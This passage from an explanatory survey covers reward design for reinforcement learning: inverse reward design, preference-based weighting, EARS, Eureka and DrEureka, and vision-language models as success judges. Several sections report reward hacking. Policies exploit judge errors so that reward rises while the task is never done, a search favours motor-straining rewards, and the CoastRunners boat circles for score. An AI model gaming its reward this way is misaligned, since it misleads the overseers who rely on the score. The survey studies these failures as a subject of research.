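$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

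A designer is therefore more likely to write a reward that leads to truly good behaviour in training, and $\beta$ sets how reliably designers manage this. Turning the probability round with Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

$P(w^*)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone looks at the written reward. $Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

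Suppose a patch of grass lies between a robot and its target. One possible reward penalises grass and sends the robot round it, over 10 squares of dirt. Another ignores grass and sends it straight across, over 2 squares of dirt and 4 of grass. The designer writes the one with the penalty. In truth, every square costs 1, and grass costs either 2 more or nothing more. With $\beta$ at 1, the calculation is:

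| True extra cost of grass | Value of going round | Value of going across | Chance that the designer writes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | −14 | 98% |
| 0 | −10 | −6 | 2% |

If both possibilities were equally likely at the start, the extra cost of 2 now has a probability of 98%.

The robot will later meet lava, which the training map does not contain. A square of lava might subtract 20 from the reward, leave it unchanged, or add 20. Neither training route crosses lava, so its weight does not affect any value in the table, and all three possibilities explain the designer's choice equally well. Their probabilities therefore do not change, even if the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

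### Planning for the worst case

On the new map, the robot can take a direct route of 4 squares, 2 of them lava, or a detour over 8 squares of dirt.

| Extra value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −44 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | +36 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava, because the direct route scores −4 and the detour scores −8. Averaging over the possible rewards leads to the same choice, since the direct route still averages −4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

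This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, good or bad. If the strange squares had been worth 20 each, it would have earned a return of −8 instead of 36. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they expect that asking the designer about uncertain cases will work better than avoiding them all.

The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The labels also made it harder for the cautious robot to infer which rewards the designer might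 have meant.

The method relies on the written reward working in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and comes close to optimising it in that environment. But five of the 30 people in the Hungry-Thirsty study wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layout. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If the features were only the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would give lava the right reward.

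### From objectives to weights

Shi and Knox's procedure builds the reward from stated objectives. After the designer finds measurable stand-ins for the objectives, the procedure removes redundant ones and then sets the weights.

The designer finds redundant quantities by drawing a diagram of which quantities cause which. A quantity is covered if the reward includes it, or if the reward covers everything that directly causes it. Suppose hard braking and sharp turns cause discomfort in a taxi, and discomfort causes complaints. Braking and turning cost 1 each to measure, discomfort costs 5 because it requires a survey, and complaints cost 3. The cheapest way to cover discomfort and complaints is to measure braking and turning, which costs 2. A network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest set of quantities to measure in any such diagram.

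This step can bring back the familiar fault of penalising a way of driving. A penalty for braking, for example, would discourage an emergency stop. Shi and Knox suggest using terms from further up the diagram as shaping rewards when the learner needs more guidance. The diagram also does not show how strongly one quantity affects another.

The software sets the weights by asking a person to choose between hypothetical outcomes. Suppose only time and money matter on a trip, and a minute is worth between nothing and a dollar. If a passenger would pay 10 dollars to arrive 20 minutes sooner, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them. If they would not pay 15 dollars for the same saving, a minute is worth between 50 and 75 cents, so each answer has halved the range.

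With more reward terms, the possible weights fill a region in several dimensions, and each question cuts the region through its centre. For $n$ terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n\log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the error the designer will accept. With five terms and $R = 1$, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes only about 37% more questions.

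The procedure assumes that the designer knows the causes, that the reward is a weighted sum, and that people answer without mistakes. If the passenger values a minute at 60 cents but wrongly refuses the first offer, the software rules out 60 cents for good. Later questions concern only the remaining values, so no later answer can contradict the mistake and reveal it. Shi and Knox count this lack of contradictions as an advantage. They prove that their algorithms work under these assumptions, but report no experiments or user trials.

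### Asking about imagined runs

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested a related method, EARS, in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. EARS produces a reward from a description of the task and of what the system can observe, without running a policy or a simulator.

Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, hold a scripted conversation to produce a short list of reward features, code to calculate each one, and a guess at its range over a whole run. The software then makes up runs by drawing a value for each feature from its range. In a pandemic task, it might compare a run with few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown to one with more cases under looser rules. A person or a language model picks the better run, and the software fits weights to the answers. It chooses pairs whose ranking varies most across the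 remaining candidate rewards, and the two runs differ in at most two features to make comparison easier.

The tests used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulations from Pan and colleagues' experiments, with two target rewards for each. The researchers scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when two rewards rank runs identically. In one set of tests, a language model answered the questions using a realistic written statement of aims. For the insulin reward that put health first, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote a reward directly from the same statement scored 0.27. For the insulin reward that put cost first, EARS scored 0.89 and direct writing scored 0.79. EARS did worse than direct writing on the traffic reward that included safe distances between cars.

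More detailed instructions improved direct writing only slightly on the health-first insulin task. Its score was 0.16 with no statement of aims and 0.21 with a description generated from the target reward's code. Both scores are averages of three runs that varied a lot.

In another set of tests, the answers came from a simulated judge based on the target reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted this judge to the same runs they used for scoring, which may make the method look better than it is. The judge also gave 1,000 to 2,000 answers, far more than most people would. No human judges took part, and nobody trained a policy on the finished rewards. The runs used for scoring came from policies trained on the target reward, so they probably contain little of the behaviour that would exploit an error in the learned reward.

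### Eureka: write, train, revise

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards as computer code. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what a reward can use. The system also needed a measure of success. It then worked in rounds:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy on each one and measures its success.
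3. It picks the best reward and reports how the value of each term changed during training.
4. GPT-4 uses the report to write 16 revised versions.

For example, if one term hardly changed, the prompt suggests rescaling it, rewriting it or dropping it. When GPT-4 received only the measure of success instead of these reports, the average score on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The researchers ran five searches per task, each lasting five rounds, for a total of 400 training runs.

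They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the experts who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka was equal or better on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%.

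The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka chose among hundreds of rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison, and the experts may have cared about things this measure left out.

### The same rewards on a real robot

In simulation, a policy can often score higher by straining its motors, so Eureka's search tends to favour rewards that don't penalise jerky movement or high torque. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) therefore instructs GPT-4 to consider safety, including stability and smoothness, when it writes the reward. DrEureka then tests the resulting policy under different simulated conditions, such as higher friction, to find where it still works. GPT-4 uses those results to choose how much to vary the physics in a final round of training.

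The researchers compared several combinations on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, which was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track:

| Reward | Variation in the simulated physics | Real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 |
| DrEureka | Chosen by people | 1.35 |
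| DrEureka | Chosen by GPT-4 (average of 16 versions) | 1.66 |

The two rows without variation suggest that the safety instruction enabled the robot to walk fairly well, since it failed to walk without the instruction. With variation chosen by people, DrEureka's reward did about as well as the human-designed one. The rest of DrEureka's advantage came from GPT-4's choice of physics, not from the reward. The human-designed policy had also learned to walk at many speeds, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

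DrEureka also trained a robot hand to turn a cube. Its policies turned the cube an average of 4.67 radians in 20 seconds, against 3.24 for the human design, but they held on to it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design never dropped it. Another policy kept the Go1 on a yoga ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, with a person holding a strap in case the robot fell.

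### Reward writing since Eureka

Later systems mostly change how the language model searches or what information it gets. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges its attempts as a tree, whereas Eureka always continues from its best reward so far. *R^2E* (2026) gives several copies of the model different roles instead of sampling many answers to the same request. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a long task into short subtasks, which need simpler rewards.

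*RDA* (2026) has its model examine the robot's movements visually to work out what went wrong, whereas Eureka's model gets only the average, lowest and highest value of each reward term. Visual feedback could expose faults that are not apparent from numbers. In CoastRunners, for example, a recording would have shown the boat burning and going in circles despite its excellent score.

Every revision of the reward still needs full training runs, which take a lot of compute. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids them by having a model rewrite the robot's control code after each attempt. This is much faster and uses much less compute, but it performs somewhat worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

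### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, so it can serve as a robot's success detector. Given a video of an attempt and the instruction, it returns a yes or no, or an estimate of progress. A sufficiently accurate model could replace the people who label attempts for Physical Intelligence's robots.

False acceptances are most harmful early in training, when nearly every attempt fails. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures. It rewards 9 successes and about 50 failures, so roughly 85% of the rewards go to failed attempts. A stricter judge that accepts 60% of successes and 0.5% of failures rewards 6 successes and about 5 failures. It misses more successes, but it gives the robot a much more reliable training signal because only about 45% of the rewards go to failed attempts.

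The judge model in *VLAW* (2026) accepted too many failed attempts when asked for a plain yes or no. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false acceptances.

A policy can still learn to exploit the errors that remain. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot practised assembling a nut with a vision-language model as the judge. The robot's reward rose during training, but it never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as judges mainly in this way. The specialised SOLE-R1 model more often failed by giving rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. This wastes training time but is safer, because the operator can see that the robot isn't improving.

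*Large Reward Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of judge on real robots. The policies learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They copied recorded movements, with more weight on those the judge scored highly. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | No judge | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
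| Put a can on a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The general model raised the average success rate from 34% to 48%, but only because of the tissue task. On the other three tasks together, success fell from 43% to 32%, which an operator testing only on tissues would have missed.

Specialised training may not always be necessary. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses a general model without further training, but only to verify success, and reports better results on difficult tasks learned from scratch. *RoboReward* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a real robot arm to move a toy monkey and open a drawer, and found that rewards from people still worked better than rewards from models.

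### Who writes the measure of success?

Eureka ranks its rewards by a measure of success that a person has to supply. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this dependence Eureka's key limitation and tries to remove it. Many later systems still depend on supplied measures. *RF-Agent* uses a given evaluation score, *EvoNav* (2026) starts from supplied metrics and constraints for robot navigation, and *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) uses measurements of network performance. One objection to these systems is that the operator still has to express the aim as a number, so the difficulty has only moved from the reward to the measure.

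The search also optimises heavily for that number, because it picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of rewards. If the number were the CoastRunners score, the search would favour rewards that teach the agent to circle.

The measure overrides the task description when the two conflict. In Eureka's DoorOpenInward test task, the described goal is to close an open door, but the measure counts a success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the door is open. A reward for closing the door would therefore have lost to a reward for opening it.

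A measure of success is usually much easier to write than a reward that an untrained policy can learn from. It can be applied at the end of a run and doesn't have to guide the robot towards success. For a task in which two robot hands open a pair of scissors, one line of code checks the position of the joint. Eureka then automates the design of the reward that helps the algorithm learn. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping that reward separate from the statement of the problem. This argument works well for opening scissors or spinning a pen, where success is easy to recognise but hard to achieve.

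Searching for the reward that scores highest on a measure works less well when the measure leaves out something people care about. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a measure may not match human intent. For a simulated humanoid, the measure was the distance it gained, so the search favoured speed. They replaced this score with a person's written comments on how the humanoid ran. Twenty users then compared videos, and a large majority preferred the new gait to the one from the highest-scoring reward, although the new gait was slightly slower.

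If the search uses human comments, however, a person has to watch each round. A vision-language model could replace that person, but its mistakes would then affect the reward. DrEureka's safety instruction also needed human knowledge, because somebody had to realise that the motors were at risk. The building managers in the Trane trials could not list all their limits in advance, so a language model writing their reward would have had to guess the missing ones.
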